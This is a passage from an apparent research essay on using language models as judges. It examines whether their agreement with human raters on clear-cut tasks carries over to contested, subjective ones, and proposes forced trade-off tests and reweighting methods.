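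The study's one comparison with people supports the same conclusion. On 74 real support conversations, the main judge's scores correlated with those of three other models at 0.75 to 0.85. The models' combined scores correlated with the participants' own ratings at about 0.40. If models and people shared one standard, the formula above would predict a correlation of about √(0.8 × 0.45), or 0.6. The comparison is rough, because the 0.45 comes from other studies and participants may rate a conversation differently from outside raters. This part of the analysis also used only 64 conversations, so the 95% interval around 0.40 is wide, from about 0.17 to 0.59. Still, low agreement among people is a reason to recruit more of them, and it doesn't show that the models' judgement is a good substitute.

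Comparing judges does catch some errors. On another quality, meant to measure how badly a model contradicted its own character, Claude scored 222 conversations high and GPT-5.4 scored 218 of those low, probably because the prompt failed to say whether 10 meant many contradictions or none. The comparison could not have revealed a belief that all the judges shared, for example about how much advice a grieving person wants. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that human ratings have not confirmed their main findings, and propose a test with at least 30 conversations and three raters, one of them trained in mental health.

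### Reasons to expect some carry-over

Whether a task is clear-cut or contested, a model judging it has to understand the text, notice errors and apply the rubric it was given. A model too weak to do this on clear-cut tasks is unlikely to manage it on contested ones, so low agreement with humans on clear-cut tasks should carry over to contested ones more reliably than high agreement does.

Cao and colleagues publish each judge's accuracy on each dataset, which allows a rough test of whether agreement on clear-cut tasks carries over to contested ones. The table shows how well the 21 judges' accuracy on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, predicted their accuracy on another benchmark with many questions about correctness and on five of the nine datasets of human preferences.

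| Dataset | What the labels record | Correlation with accuracy on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| PPE Best-of-K | Mostly correctness | 0.95 |
| WebGPT | Human preferences | 0.77 |
| Arena-Expert | Human preferences | 0.75 |
| HelpSteer2 | Human preferences | 0.74 |
| SHP | Human preferences | 0.34 |
| MT-Bench | Human preferences | −0.12 |

Skill on checkable questions carried over almost completely to other checkable questions and quite well to three of the preference datasets, but it predicted little on SHP and nothing on MT-Bench. Qwen3.5 122B was right 88% of the time on JudgeBench but matched people's choices on MT-Bench only 51% of the time, while Gemma 3 27B scored 67% on JudgeBench and 74% on MT-Bench. The pattern is much the same without the three judges that did worst on JudgeBench. Some of the MT-Bench result may come from ties, because a judge could call a pair a tie when people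 had chosen a winner. Even then, judges would differ in how they handle close calls, and JudgeBench did not reveal that difference.

Models have also come close to people on some subjective questions, as in *EUDAIMONIA* and on the 14 political science tasks that Nakamura and colleagues recoded. Both studies gave models and people written rules, which settle some of the trade-offs a judge would otherwise have to make.

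The simplest rival explanation is that models agree with people wherever people agree with each other. In the Microsoft study, the models' angle from people tended to be smaller where people agreed more, with a rank correlation of −0.78 across nine combinations of rubric and topic. A more elaborate measure of the structure of people's disagreement predicted the angle no better. Researchers can therefore expect models to diverge more from people where people disagree, but nine combinations are too few to separate subjectivity from other causes, such as vague rubrics that confuse both people and models.

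A model's agreement with people may also fall no further on contested items than a person's would. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) describes scenarios to ten people, who choose between two courses of action, and counts how often a model prefers the action that most of them chose. When eight of the ten agreed, the larger models' agreement with the majority was in the low to mid 80s per cent. The paper treats this as regular divergence from clear social norms. But a person picked at random from the ten would match that majority only 80% of the time, so the larger models did about as well as a person. Models with fewer than 25 billion parameters often did only slightly better than chance on these scenarios and considerably better on unanimous ones, so testing them only on unanimous scenarios would have badly overstated their agreement on contested ones.

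### Testing whether agreement carries over

The most direct test uses items that force a judge to trade one quality off against another. For example, a researcher could fix answer A's scores at 9 for accuracy and 4 for warmth, then write several versions of answer B that all score 6 for accuracy but get steadily warmer.

| Warmth of answer B | Accuracy weight above which a judge prefers A |
|---|---|
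| 5 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.57 |
| 9 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.67 |

A judge that prefers A until B's warmth reaches 7 has an accuracy weight between 0.40 and 0.50. Running the same series with people shows the range of weights they use and whether the judge's weight falls inside it. People and the judge should also score accuracy and warmth separately, in case they disagree about how warm an answer is rather than how much warmth matters. The series needs repeating on different kinds of question, because the right balance for a tax query is probably wrong for a question about bereavement. Cao and colleagues make a similar point about their own fitted weights, which use one fixed balance for each dataset.

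*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) uses forced trade-offs of this kind, asking people and models to choose between patients who need a transplant. Models often matched the majority in unambiguous cases but diverged sharply from people when the patients' claims conflicted. They also tended to give one firm recommendation where people were persistently divided. Training on a small number of human decisions brought the models closer, but they still did not express indecision in the same cases as people. This is the clearest evidence that agreement on easy cases does not always carry over to contested ones, although choosing who gets a kidney is very different from grading summaries.

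Asking models for their reasons might show in advance that they will disagree with people on contested tasks. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) had people and models judge ethical questions and choose the moral reasons for their answers. The strongest models matched the human majority on most answers, but their reasons differed systematically from people's. Two judges who reach the same verdict for different reasons should disagree when those reasons support different verdicts. The study did not test this prediction, and a model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer.

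Researchers can also grade items or whole tasks by how contested they are, and compare the model with a person at each level. The people who determine which items are contested must not also supply the human score, for the reasons He and colleagues showed with their split panels. Clear-cut items may also make up only a small part of a real task. In He and colleagues' data, all six raters gave the same score on only 8.5% of commit messages for how well the message described the change, and on 21% for how well it explained the reason. On nearly half of the messages, the highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

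Whole tasks are harder to compare than items because they usually differ in subject, raters and scale as well as in subjectivity. The Microsoft design avoids this problem by asking several questions about the same items. A larger version could ask ten or twenty questions, including a few on which people nearly always agree, and use six raters instead of three. This would show whether models' agreement with people falls steadily as questions become more subjective. With many model judges, it would also show whether the best judge on the clear-cut questions is the best on the others.

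If a judge has the wrong weights, a fairly small number of contested labels may correct them. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute verdicts and fitted new weights to the datasets' own labels. With 256 labels per dataset, the four judges they tested this way gained between 1.7 and 4.1 percentage points on new items. With all available labels, the 21 judges gained an average of 5.0 points on preference datasets, but only 1.8 points on five benchmarks with more objective labels. The second average excludes a sixth benchmark whose correct answer was always the plainer one. One would expect this difference if weights matter most on contested items, although the new weights can also correct a judge that calls too many ties.
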